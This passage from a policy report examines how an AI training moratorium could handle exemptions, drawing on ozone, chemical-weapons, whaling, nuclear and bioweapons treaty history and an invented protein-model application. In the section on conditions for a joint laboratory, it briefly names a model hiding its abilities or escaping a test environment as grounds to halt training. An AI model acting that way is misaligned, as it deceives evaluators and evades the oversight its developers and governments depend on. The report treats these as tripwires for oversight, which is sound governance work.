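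Limits on chips offer better protection, since a researcher who leaves without the weights still needs a large cluster. They protect less if the researcher has learned to train the same model with a tenth of the compute. Governments could also make leaving less attractive. Barnett and Scher suggest studying the programmes that paid former Soviet scientists not to work on nuclear technology. Departures from a laboratory confined to safety research would be less dangerous, because its staff would learn less about training stronger models.

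### Conditions for allowing the project

Barnett and Scher imagine that a long moratorium might include an international project to develop advanced AI slowly and cautiously, but they don't endorse a design. They list the conditions for such an exception among about 400 open research questions. Several of these bear directly on a joint laboratory:

- What multilateral controls would make the project properly democratic?
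- What safety and security precautions would it need?
- How could its staff recognise that their approach had become too dangerous?
- How would countries share the benefits?
- What could the others do if a party with sole control of AI development broke the agreement?

Forethought gives the most detailed answers on voting and benefits, and Hausenloy and colleagues give the most detailed answers on security. Nobody has a convincing test for when the laboratory may build a stronger model. The members could at least agree in advance on results that would force the laboratory to stop, such as a model hiding its abilities or getting out of a test environment, and let outside evaluators report them directly to every government. A laboratory for safety research could open before such a test exists. Training beyond the existing frontier could then require a separate agreement, with a larger majority.

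A staged treaty might also be easier to begin. In Wood's collection, Robert Whitfield of the One World Trust suggests a quick first treaty that keeps the great powers' vetoes, followed by a stronger agreement more like Baruch's. Intelsat also started with a temporary agreement, but its members could expect the American lead to shrink before they negotiated the permanent one. If the laboratory had built a much stronger model before the second agreement was negotiated, its host country might have little reason to give up control.

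The hardest question is what happens if a state breaks the agreement. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants wanted to spread the authority's plants among countries, so that a state that seized the plants on its territory would gain no decisive lead and the others would have time to respond. A joint AI laboratory would give less warning, because a host that seized half of its chips and a copy of its latest model could continue the work the same day at about half the speed. Barnett and Scher also ask how a halt could survive a change of government, and want it to be sturdier than the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which the United States left in 2018. It would help to put the main data centres in countries that couldn't use them alone, but the countries best able to power and protect such a site would also gain the most from seizing it.

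## How exemptions would be granted, reviewed and withdrawn

A joint laboratory would be one very large exception. A moratorium would also have to handle smaller requests, such as one from a university that wants to train a protein model above the compute ceiling. The drafters of an exemption procedure have to settle:

- who may apply, a developer or only its government
- who decides, and by what majority
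- who has the burden of proof, meaning who loses if the evidence is unclear
- what the applicant has to show
- how much the exemption permits, and for how long
- what the decision-maker publishes
- who inspects the work
- who can appeal
- who can withdraw the exemption, and on what grounds

### Methyl bromide and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, has two procedures for exemptions. The older one, from 1992, covers essential uses. A use is essential if it has no feasible alternative and is either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. Most of these exemptions were for asthma inhalers, which used ozone-depleting gases called CFCs to propel the medicine.

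The second procedure covers critical uses of methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil and stored goods. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005, and developing countries by 2015. The test for an exemption is more commercial than the one for essential uses. According to TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2024), it has five parts:

1. A lack of methyl bromide would significantly disrupt a market.
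2. The user has no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment.
3. The user has taken all feasible steps to reduce use and emissions.
4. Existing stocks can't meet the need.
5. Someone is making an appropriate effort to develop alternatives and get them approved.

Governments apply on behalf of their farmers, usually in January. A committee of specialists under TEAP, the treaty's technical panel, reviews the applications in the spring. Its members declare their interests and must reach consensus on a recommendation. They can recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, or ask for more information. They apply standard limits, such as 20 grams per square metre for certified nursery plants, and reduce requests that exceed them without a good reason.

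The parties then decide at their annual meeting. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2015) calls the results "consensus decisions". Each government divides its share among domestic users. EPA's rule for 2006 allocated new production and existing stocks separately (EPA, 2006).

For 2005, governments asked for 18,704 tonnes in more than 140 applications, and the parties granted 86% of that amount. The table shows the exempted tonnage for all countries since then, with figures up to 2024 from TEAP.

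| Year | Tonnes | Year | Tonnes | Year | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 2012 | 1,261 | 2019 | 117 |
| 2006 | 13,418 | 2013 | 611 | 2020 | 89 |
| 2007 | 9,161 | 2014 | 484 | 2021 | 70 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 2015 | 745 | 2022 | 44 |
| 2009 | 5,255 | 2016 | 658 | 2023 | 53 |
| 2010 | 3,867 | 2017 | 290 | 2024 | 3.9 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 2018 | 245 | 2025 | 2.85 |

The rise in 2015 came from developing countries, whose own deadline had just arrived. The 2025 figure of 2.85 tonnes, for a single Canadian use, comes from *Decision XXXVI/8* of the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol. Canada must subtract any available stocks from that amount and report by 1 February, and it has promised not to apply for 2026.

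This is a good record for a procedure that began with such large exemptions. Yearly expiry probably helped, because governments had to justify every renewal. But the procedure had serious weaknesses.

The parties did not apply the rule on stocks strictly. US companies held 12,994 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2004, more than the 9,553 tonnes that the parties exempted for the United States in 2005. Read literally, the rule left no room for new production, yet the country acquired another 7,613 tonnes for critical uses that year. TEAP notes that stocks are private property, that some may be for other purposes, and that trade needs a reserve. The United States did use some of its stocks, and in December 2005 EPA released a further 611 tonnes from them for critical uses (EPA 2005).

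Reporting is also incomplete, because only countries that apply for exemptions have to report their stocks. TEAP thinks unreported stocks may amount to about 1,000 tonnes, roughly 350 times the amount exempted for 2025, so a fall in exemptions does not prove that farmers have switched to alternatives. The treaty's controls also exclude pest treatment of traded goods, which has used thousands of tonnes a year without case-by-case review.

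Canada's last international exemption for methyl bromide was small, but a questionable local rule helped it persist. The exemption, for growing strawberry plants on Prince Edward Island, stayed at 5.261 tonnes a year from 2011 to 2020. The provincial government prohibits the main alternative, chloropicrin, because it might contaminate groundwater. But it allows a mixture of methyl bromide and chloropicrin, and tests since 2015 have found neither chemical in the groundwater.

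A separate Implementation Committee examines possible violations and recommends a response to the parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The parties had to settle the committee's unresolved membership at an extraordinary meeting in July 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026).

### Small quantities of chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on quantity limits and inspection instead of yearly votes. Its strictest rules cover Schedule 1 chemicals, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. UK government (2016) guidance describes these as substances that states have developed or used as weapons and that have little or no peaceful use. A state may still keep small amounts for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, or for protective purposes such as testing gas masks and antidotes.

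The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives these limits:

| Where | Limit | International inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 1 tonne at any time, and 1 tonne acquired per year | Through the facilities below |
| One "single small-scale facility" | Within the national tonne; no reaction vessel above 100 litres | Yes |
| One other facility for protective work | 10 kg per year | Yes |
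| Other research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities | 10 kg per year each | Yes |
| Laboratories not doing protective work | Less than 100 g per year each | No |

The government approves its own facilities, but it has to send the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) a detailed description of a new small-scale facility at least 180 days before work begins, and agree inspection procedures with the OPCW. Every year, the government declares what the facility made and what it expects to make next. Inspectors visit and can install instruments on site. They check the declared quantities, which is much easier than judging a scientist's intentions.

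The national limit prevents many reasonable exemptions from adding up to a dangerous total. The MIRI draft has no equivalent for training runs above its ceiling. Drafters could add one, such as a limit of 10^25 FLOP of exempted training per country per year.

A state may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, which may not pass them on, and both must give 30 days' notice. The parties later relaxed the notice period for medical or diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison. This change was sensible because it eased one burdensome rule without weakening the rest.

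The Chemical Weapons Convention's allowance for laboratories is a weak point. A hundred grams of VX contains thousands of lethal doses, and the convention doesn't limit the number of laboratories that may each make almost that much without declaring it. The national limit of one tonne still applies, but inspectors can't add up quantities that nobody reports. A FLOP threshold that applies to each training run separately has the same problem.

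Lists of chemicals also become outdated. The convention entered into force in 1997, but the parties didn't amend its lists until 2019, when they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1 (OPCW, *Declarations Handbook*, 2022). Most of the additions were Novichok nerve agents, which had been publicly known since the 1990s. The parties acted only after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. Using an unlisted poison as a weapon was already illegal, but states had to declare these agents as Schedule 1 chemicals only after the amendment (OPCW, 2020). An outdated list of approved AI methods would be too strict rather than too lax, because new methods would remain forbidden until somebody added them.

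### Exceptions to the gain-of-function pause

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding for this work to stop voluntarily.

The head of a funding agency could grant an exception if the research was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The pause stopped 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) released 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, before the government lifted the pause in December 2017. Some of the MERS projects aimed to develop infected mice for testing drugs and vaccines, which scientists urgently needed because MERS had no proven treatment.

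The large share of exceptions may mean that the original definition covered work that was never especially dangerous, so it doesn't show that NIH was too lenient. But NIH was judging projects it had chosen to fund, and the criterion concerned only the urgency of the research. Applicants did not have to show that the experiment was safe or that no safer method would answer the question. A moratorium on AI training should test need and danger separately, because a model can be urgently needed and still be dangerous.

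### MIRI's monitored tier and *Certified Safe*

The MIRI draft is strictest about checks before and during training. In the monitored tier, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must give the technical body all the code and data, plus an estimate of the compute, before the American and Chinese inspectors decide. Inspectors from either country can require changes but can't take any data away.

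The technical body can agree in advance to a set of small changes, such as adjustments to settings, that engineers can make during the run without a new application. It can also ask for checkpoints and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. After training, it may test the finished model to decide whether the thresholds are still low enough.

This would make secret changes hard, but a developer might wait months for permission to use a harmless improvement. Scher and colleagues let the technical body change the list of approved methods, subject to an American or Chinese veto, but they give no deadline or test for approving a method.

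The exemption for larger runs is less detailed. The technical body must oversee the run, but the draft does not require the applicant to show a need for the model or specify when the exemption ends. Many details in the draft are provisional, and its annexes could fill these gaps.

*Certified Safe* (2024) has a more complete sequence of approvals for ordinary regulation of frontier models in the United States. It takes aircraft certification as its main example:

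1. Before training, the regulator authorises the run on the basis of a timeline, predicted abilities, and security measures it has checked.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card, which states how the developer may release it and what safety measures must continue.

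Separating permission to train from permission to release would be useful in a moratorium, because a model may turn out more dangerous than its application suggested. The comparison with aircraft has two limits. First, engineers have a good idea of what makes an aircraft safe, but for AI, *Certified Safe* lists choosing requirements and designing reliable experiments among the main unsolved problems. Second, a developer might use a model internally without permission to release it.

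| | Critical uses of methyl bromide | Schedule 1 chemicals | MIRI exemption above 10^24 FLOP | *Certified Safe* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Government | No application; government declares | Not stated | Company |
| Decision-maker | All parties | Government approves its own facilities | Head of the technical body; US or Chinese veto | National regulator |
| Test | Need, no alternative, no stocks | Permitted purpose and justified quantity | "Deemed safe" | Every requirement for release |
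| Quantity limit | Tonnes for each use | 1 tonne per country | Not stated | No fixed ceiling |
| Duration | Usually one year | Continuing, with yearly declarations | Not stated | Duties continue after release |

### An invented application for a protein model

Suppose a Danish university wants to train a model that designs enzymes and antibodies. Training its 100 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens of protein data would take 3×10^24 FLOP, three times MIRI's ceiling. On MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 H100s would finish the run in about 35 days. The following procedure combines the MIRI draft with the most useful parts of the others.

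The Danish government submits the university's code, data and compute estimate. Following the methyl bromide criteria, the university also has to show why it can't use an existing protein model or train a smaller one. It includes results from three smaller runs, the largest of which used 9×10^23 FLOP and was approved under the monitored tier. The results suggest the proposed larger model would design working antibodies much more often.

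**Review.** The technical body confirms that the model counts as narrow, then looks for ways to reduce the request. It finds that a fifth of the data is near-duplicates, and removing them cuts the run to 4 trillion tokens and 2.4×10^24 FLOP. It also finds a training method that isn't on the approved list, which the university replaces with an older one. Separate biosecurity reviewers remove data on viruses that infect people.

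The exemption allows the university to use up to 2.4×10^24 FLOP, including failed attempts, within 12 months and at one monitored facility. The model's weights must stay at that facility, and outside scientists may use the model only after an identity check. The technical body publishes the exemption's purpose, compute limit and conditions, along with the reasons for its decision, but not the university's code or any dangerous biological details.

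**Monitoring.** The university provides a checkpoint after every 3×10^23 FLOP, about every three and a half days. At the fifth checkpoint, tests show that the model has become unexpectedly good at designing toxins, and the technical body orders a pause. After two weeks, the technical body lets the run continue, provided the finished model refuses requests for toxin designs. The 12-month period should stop during such a pause, because otherwise an inspector could end a project by taking too long.

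**Expiry and withdrawal.** Permission to train ends when the run is complete or after 12 months, and any unused compute allowance lapses. Training a successor model requires a new application. A farmer uses up methyl bromide, but a model can still be used after its training permit expires, so the university needs separate permission to run it. The technical body could review that permission each year and withdraw it if users find a way around the model's safeguards.

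The university could not have appealed under the MIRI draft if the technical body had refused its application. Denmark could raise a dispute and ask the Executive Council to help resolve it, but the United States and China both sit on that council, and one of them might have vetoed the application. An independent panel could at least check whether the reviewers had followed the procedure and understood the facts. It should be able to order a new review, but not approve a dangerous run itself.

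### How voting rules and the burden of proof change the result

Suppose a council of 15 countries has to decide on an application for an exemption. Nine members, including the United States, are satisfied that the model is safe enough. Four, including China, are undecided, and two think it is dangerous. The undecided members vote against the exemption if the applicant has to prove safety, but for it if objectors have to prove danger.

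| Voting rule | Applicant must prove safety (9 for, 6 against) | Objectors must prove danger (13 for, 2 against) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Granted | Granted |
| Two-thirds majority | Refused | Granted |
| US and China must both agree | Refused | Granted |
| All 15 must agree | Refused | Refused |
| Granted unless three-quarters object | Granted | Granted |

Requiring everyone's agreement becomes much stricter as the council grows. If each member independently accepted a sound application 95% of the time, two members would both accept it 90% of the time, but 15 would all accept it only 46% of the time. Real votes are not independent, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol have regularly reached consensus. But those parties gain little by refusing an exemption to another country's strawberry growers, whereas a rival in AI might veto a good application to protect its own companies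 or to win a trade concession.

The burden of proof also determines what happens if reviewers miss a deadline. *Certified Safe* describes how the US drug law of 1938 let a company sell a drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected it within 60 days. In the early 1960s, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data. The drug caused severe birth defects, mostly in other countries, and Congress strengthened the law in 1962. MIRI's earlier draft would similarly have let medium-sized training runs proceed if reviewers missed the deadline, but the current draft drops that rule.

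Applicants should have to prove that runs above the ceiling are safe. A wrongful approval is harder to correct than a wrongful refusal, because a university can apply again but nobody can recall published weights. Requiring this proof would delay some useful medicines. Deadlines and written reasons would reduce the delay, provided that a missed deadline leads to automatic review by the independent panel and not to automatic approval.

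Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, should go ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop them. The MIRI draft instead requires the council to approve them unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own laboratories. Scher and colleagues modelled this provision on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council's members vote to stop it within 12 hours. With that rule, a country suspected of exceeding its exemption could not block the inspection by itself.

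## How research and peaceful-purpose exemptions were abused under earlier treaties

Exemptions are hard to police under self-certification, where the party that wants an exemption also decides whether it qualifies. Japan issued its own permits to hunt whales for research, India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor it had received for peaceful use, and the Soviet Union developed biological weapons in institutes that claimed to do medical research. The three governments varied greatly in openness, from Japan, which reported its catches every year, to the Soviet Union, which denied that its programme existed.

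### Japan's permits for scientific whaling

The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling aimed to conserve whales so that the whaling industry could continue. Article VIII lets any member government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions the government "thinks fit". Whaling under such a permit is exempt from the rest of the convention, and the whalers may sell the meat. The government must report each permit. Since 1979 it has also had to show its plans to the Scientific Committee of the International Whaling Commission, the treaty's governing body. The committee can comment on the plans but cannot block the permit. According to the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the committee generally does not adopt a majority view when its members disagree.

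Japan made little use of the article at first. In the 31 years before the moratorium on commercial whaling, 840 whales were killed under Japanese permits, according to *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*, a fact sheet from the conservation group WWF. The commission's members adopted the moratorium in 1982. Japan objected, which freed it from the rule, but withdrew its objection in 1986 after the United States threatened Japan's access to valuable fishing grounds. The following season, Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic.

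The International Whaling Commission's *Total catches* lists catches totaling 17,637 whales under Japanese research permits between 1987 and 2019. That is about 550 a year, compared with 27 a year before the whaling moratorium. The research hunt was still smaller than the commercial hunt it replaced. Japanese ships killed 1,941 minke whales in the Antarctic in 1986/87, the last commercial season, and 273 in the first research season.

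Iceland, Norway and South Korea also issued permits under the same article. Iceland killed 362 whales under its permits from 1986 to 1989. *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, reports that Iceland exported most of the products to Japan.

The number of whales Japan said it needed changed considerably. Its 1987 plan called for 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year. Japan then dropped the sperm whales and reduced the minke whales to 300, saying that smaller samples could give accurate results if the programme ran longer. In 1995 it raised the minke number to 400. By 2005 the programme had killed more than 6,700 minke whales.

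### The second Antarctic programme in court

In November 2005 Japan began a larger programme, JARPA II, without waiting for the Scientific Committee's final review of the first one. The researchers wanted to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model how whale species compete for food, study the structure of whale populations and improve the management of minke whales. The programme had no end date. The table compares the planned catches with the International Whaling Commission's figures, which include whales that the crews killed but lost.

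| Season | Minke whales | Fin whales | Humpback whales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full yearly plan | 850, plus or minus 10% | 50 | 50 |
| 2005/06 | 856 | 10 | 0 |
| 2006/07 | 508 | 3 | 0 |
| 2007/08 | 551 | 0 | 0 |
| 2008/09 | 680 | 1 | 0 |
| 2009/10 | 507 | 1 | 0 |
| 2010/11 | 171 | 2 | 0 |
| 2011/12 | 266 | 1 | 0 |
| 2012/13 | 103 | 0 | 0 |
| 2013/14 | 251 | 0 | 0 |

The first two seasons were a trial with a target of ten fin whales and no humpbacks. Over all nine seasons, Japan caught about half the minke whales it had planned to catch and very few fin whales or humpbacks.

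Australia sued Japan over its whaling in May 2010. Japan had published its research plan and reported its permits, but it was difficult to show that the whaling was not the scientific research Japan said it was. Australian and other scientists had spent years studying whales with satellite tags, small tissue samples, photographs and underwater microphones. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *The laws of whaling*, this work helped Australia argue that researchers could get much of the information without killing whales.

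Japan first argued that Article VIII stood apart from the rest of the convention. It also argued that the government issuing a permit was best placed to judge the research and had a "margin of appreciation", meaning some discretion that a court should respect. On this view, the judges could ask only whether a decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, Japan accepted a stricter test of whether the decision was objectively reasonable. ASIL's *Australia v. Japan*, a summary by an association of international lawyers, adds that Japan argued that the species it hunted were not endangered and that the moratorium had no scientific basis.

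The court agreed that a government may refuse a permit or attach conditions. But whether the whaling is for scientific research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception", the judges wrote. They asked two questions:

1. Does the programme involve scientific research?
2. Are its design and implementation, including the use of lethal methods, reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives?

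The judges declined to define scientific research or to rule on the merit of Japan's objectives. They also did not look for a hidden motive, despite some evidence of one. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency had told a parliamentary committee that the programme was necessary for a stable supply of minke whale meat. The court held that a government may have several motives and may sell the meat, but that only the research can justify the number of whales killed.

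JARPA II passed the first test and failed the second, mainly for these reasons:

- By Japan's own calculations, the planned samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to give statistically useful results.
- Japan based the minke sample on a six-year study and the other samples on a 12-year study, though it wanted to compare the species. Its own expert called the six-year period "arbitrary".
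- The judges found no evidence that Japan had studied whether other methods could replace some of the killing.
- Japan kept its targets after missing them for years, and said that smaller catches could still give useful results.

Japan blamed the small catches partly on a ship fire and sabotage by the anti-whaling group Sea Shepherd. The judges thought sabotage could explain some of the shortfall. But the minke catch had already fallen to little more than 500 in the two seasons before the sabotage that Japan described. And if 500 whales were enough for useful research, it was unclear why the plan needed 850.

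The programme had also produced little science. By the time of the hearings, Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under it but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. One paper used data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither addressed the programme's objectives. Japan replied that nobody could fairly judge the results before the first periodic review, due in 2014.

The first Antarctic programme had a better publication record. The Institute of Cetacean Research held the permits, and its *Scientific contribution from JARPA/JARPAII/NEWREP-A* (2017) lists 13 papers for 1991 alone. Nine were peer-reviewed, and eight of those used data from killed whales. The court did not rule on that programme, but even a productive programme could fail the court's second test if it killed many more whales than its research needed.

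On 31 March 2014 the court decided by 12 votes to four that the permits for JARPA II fell outside Article VIII, and ordered Japan to revoke them. Japan had therefore been breaking the moratorium for nine years. Judge Owada of Japan, one of the four dissenters, thought the majority had misunderstood the basic character of the convention. The court also found, by 13 votes to three, that Japan had nonetheless met its procedural duties, because it had submitted its plan in time and with the required information.

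### A new programme, then withdrawal

Japan caught no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014/15 season. But the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *The Judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in the case* points out that the judgment had not ruled out killing whales for research. Japan soon proposed a new programme to kill 333 minke whales a year. Experts concluded in a 2015 report that the proposal "does not demonstrate the need for lethal sampling", according to Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction*. Japan went ahead anyway and killed 1,337 whales in four seasons.

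In October 2015 Japan excluded disputes about the sea's living resources from the cases that other countries could bring against it at the court (Government of Japan, 2015), so a second lawsuit like Australia's was no longer possible. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan based this decision on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which has its own procedure for settling disputes. Other governments could still use that procedure.

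In December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the whaling commission. Scroll.in's *Japan to quit International Whaling Commission, resume commercial hunts from July 2019* quotes Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Yoshihide Suga, complaining that the commission no longer reflected the convention's aim of an orderly whaling industry. Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic and began commercial whaling in its own waters on 1 July 2019. It killed 307 whales in 2020, compared with 640 in its last full year of whaling under research permits, including the 2018/19 Antarctic season.

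The judgment may have contributed to this reduction, but cost probably mattered too. Experts quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Japan to resume commercial whaling after pulling out of IWC* noted that leaving the IWC would save Japan the money it spent on Antarctic whaling, and that fewer people than ever were eating whale meat. The Institute of Cetacean Research now describes gathering data for future commercial whaling as a major focus of its permit programmes. That aim was compatible with Article VIII, since the convention was meant to support a whaling industry, but it also gave Japan a reason to keep its fleet working.

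### India's peaceful nuclear explosion

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids its non-nuclear members to make nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and promises an exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that non-nuclear members do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use.

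Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty deals with peaceful nuclear explosions. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to use them to dig canals, build reservoirs and release natural gas, and the Soviet Union eventually carried out more than a hundred. A device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city, so the treaty's drafters did not want other countries to develop their own. Under Article V, the nuclear powers would instead provide such explosions cheaply and under international observation, but they never set up this service.

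India refused to join the treaty, which it considered unfair because five countries could keep their weapons. Its 1974 test therefore did not violate the treaty. The dispute was about two supply agreements from 1956. Canada supplied a research reactor called CIRUS, on condition that India use it and its products only for peaceful purposes. The United States supplied heavy water, which lets such a reactor run on natural uranium, for peaceful research. Neither agreement defined "peaceful" or provided for international inspections.

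A reactor like CIRUS turns some of its uranium into plutonium. In the 1960s India built a plant to separate the plutonium from the used fuel, which made sense because it wanted to use plutonium in future power reactors. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing roughly six kilograms of plutonium under the desert near Pokhran in Rajasthan. It had prepared the test in secret but announced it the same day as a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

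Canada and the United States considered this a misuse of their help. Both had warned India in the early 1970s that they would not accept such an explosion as peaceful, but India had never agreed. It said that it was studying uses such as mining and earthmoving, and that the agreements did not exclude them. Its argument had some merit, because the United States had run its own programme of peaceful nuclear explosions since 1957.

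India's account of the 1974 test's purpose is less convincing. A serious engineering programme would have needed a series of experiments, but India carried out no further explosions until 1998, when it openly tested weapons. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the scientific team, said that the 1974 device had been a bomb. His remark is strong evidence of the test's purpose, but it doesn't settle what "peaceful" meant in a 1956 agreement.

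Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. In September 1974 an existing committee of exporters published a list of items its members would sell to countries outside the treaty only if the IAEA could inspect their use. Seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its 1978 guidelines require buyers to accept inspections and to promise not to use the goods in any nuclear explosive, whatever its stated purpose. They also call for restraint in selling technology to enrich uranium or separate plutonium.

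These rules closed both gaps in the 1956 agreements, but only for new sales. India kept its plutonium, its separation plant and its expertise, and ran CIRUS until 2010. In 1992 the group began requiring most buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. In 2008 it exempted India from that requirement, although India had still not joined the treaty.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

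The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". "Prophylactic" means preventing disease, for example with vaccines. Peaceful work therefore falls outside the ban's scope, and a laboratory needs no permit under the convention to keep anthrax for vaccine research. The convention separately bans weapons and equipment for delivering germs in war.

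The Biological Weapons Convention sets no numerical limits on the biological agents a member may keep for peaceful purposes, and it created no inspectors, so in practice each member judges its own work. A country that suspects another can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation of itself.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and was one of the three governments that administered its membership. In the early 1970s it also founded Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. Some of its staff did this work, while others developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox, alongside the army's own laboratories. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme at its peak.

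The first strong evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when an army facility in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but several American scientists found the meat explanation plausible when Soviet doctors presented it in the 1980s.

In 1992 and 1993 a team led by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier found the bad-meat explanation plausible, was able to investigate in Sverdlovsk. The researchers mapped where the anthrax victims had been during the day in early April 1979. Most had been in a narrow zone, about four kilometres long, that was directly downwind of the army facility on 2 April. Sheep and cattle had died farther along the same line, and bad meat would not have produced that pattern.

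Defectors exposed the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described what the network did. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in 1990, and their experts visited four sites in January 1991. The facilities seemed far too large for the claimed research, but their Soviet hosts denied making weapons. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and provided more details.

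That year the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had continued and ordered its end. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits stopped in the mid-1990s without giving outsiders access to the main Russian military laboratories. Foreign governments therefore could not confirm that Russia had shut down the whole programme.

The convention changed much less than nuclear export controls did after the Indian test. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year about certain laboratories and outbreaks, but many have not done so regularly. In 1995 they began negotiating a protocol that would have created inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

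### Misusing a permission and hiding a violation

Japan and India defended their conduct openly, while the Soviet Union hid its violation, so the three cases are not abuse in the same sense. Japan relied on a real exemption, disclosed how it used it, and lost an argument about scale. India based its defense on an undefined word. Soviet leaders broke the ban and lied about it. They never claimed that filling weapons with anthrax was peaceful, and no reading of the convention would have permitted it.

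The allowance for peaceful work helped the violators hide what they were doing. A factory that makes vaccines or antibiotics needs many of the same tanks, dryers and trained staff as one that makes germ weapons, so foreign governments could not treat the buildings alone as evidence of a violation. They could have done so if the convention had banned all work with dangerous germs, but such a ban would also have ended much of the world's vaccine research.

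In 2001 journalists reported that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from ordinary commercial equipment. The US government said it needed to understand the threat in order to defend against it. Critics replied that the Biological Weapons Convention's allowance for protection covers germs and toxins but not bombs. Unlike the Soviet case, this was a real dispute about the limits of the exemption, and an independent reviewer with access to the projects could have settled it.

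### Which weaknesses mattered in each case

| | Japan's whaling | India's test | Soviet programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged the purpose | Japan, until the 2014 judgment | India; suppliers could object | The Soviet Union |
| Test of purpose | "Scientific research", undefined | "Peaceful", undefined | Types and quantities with a peaceful justification |
| Quantity limit | Set by Japan | None | No figures |
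| Outside checks | Reports and advisory review | None | None |
| How the facts came out | Japan's own reports | India's announcement | An accident and defectors |
| What remained | Ships and crews | Plutonium, a separation plant and expertise | Factories and trained staff |

Self-certification did the most damage in whaling. Japan hunted openly, so an independent committee with the power to refuse permits could have stopped or reduced the hunt before it began. Instead, 27 years passed between the first research season and the judgment. Such a committee would have made much less difference in the Soviet case, because the government kept its programme secret and would not have applied for a permit.

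The court's test of purpose is useful because it doesn't require proof of what officials secretly intended. The judges compared Japan's plan with its stated aims and then with what Japan did. A similar comparison would probably have gone against India, which said it was studying civil engineering but carried out only one explosion in 24 years. But the comparison requires a detailed plan. A ruling can stop an activity that continues from year to year, such as whaling, but it can come too late when a single act is enough, as when India showed with one nuclear test that it could build a bomb.

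A limit on quantities does little if the applicant sets it, as Japan did. For plutonium, the limit would also have to cover the total stock, not just the amount separated each year. A country allowed to separate one kilogram a year would have enough for a device like India's after six years. Limits work even less well for germs, because a laboratory can grow a large batch from a tiny sample. Inspectors would also have to check the size of the production equipment, which made the British and American visitors suspicious in 1991.

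Inspections would have added almost nothing in the whaling case, because the catches were public. They would probably have mattered most in India, where inspectors who measured the plutonium could have noticed before the test that some was missing. Even then, India could have replied that it was preparing a peaceful explosion. The suppliers needed both inspections and a clear ban on explosives, which the 1978 guidelines contain.

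Equipment and skills built up under a permission can outlast it. Japan's whalers killed 79 whales under research permits in 2019 and 256 commercially the same year. The commercial hunt would have been much harder if the fleet had been idle since 1987. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States paid to dismantle a large anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan and to employ former weapons scientists in civilian research. Nobody made a comparable effort to reduce India's nuclear capability, and India would almost certainly have refused.

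### Why three cases give no failure rate

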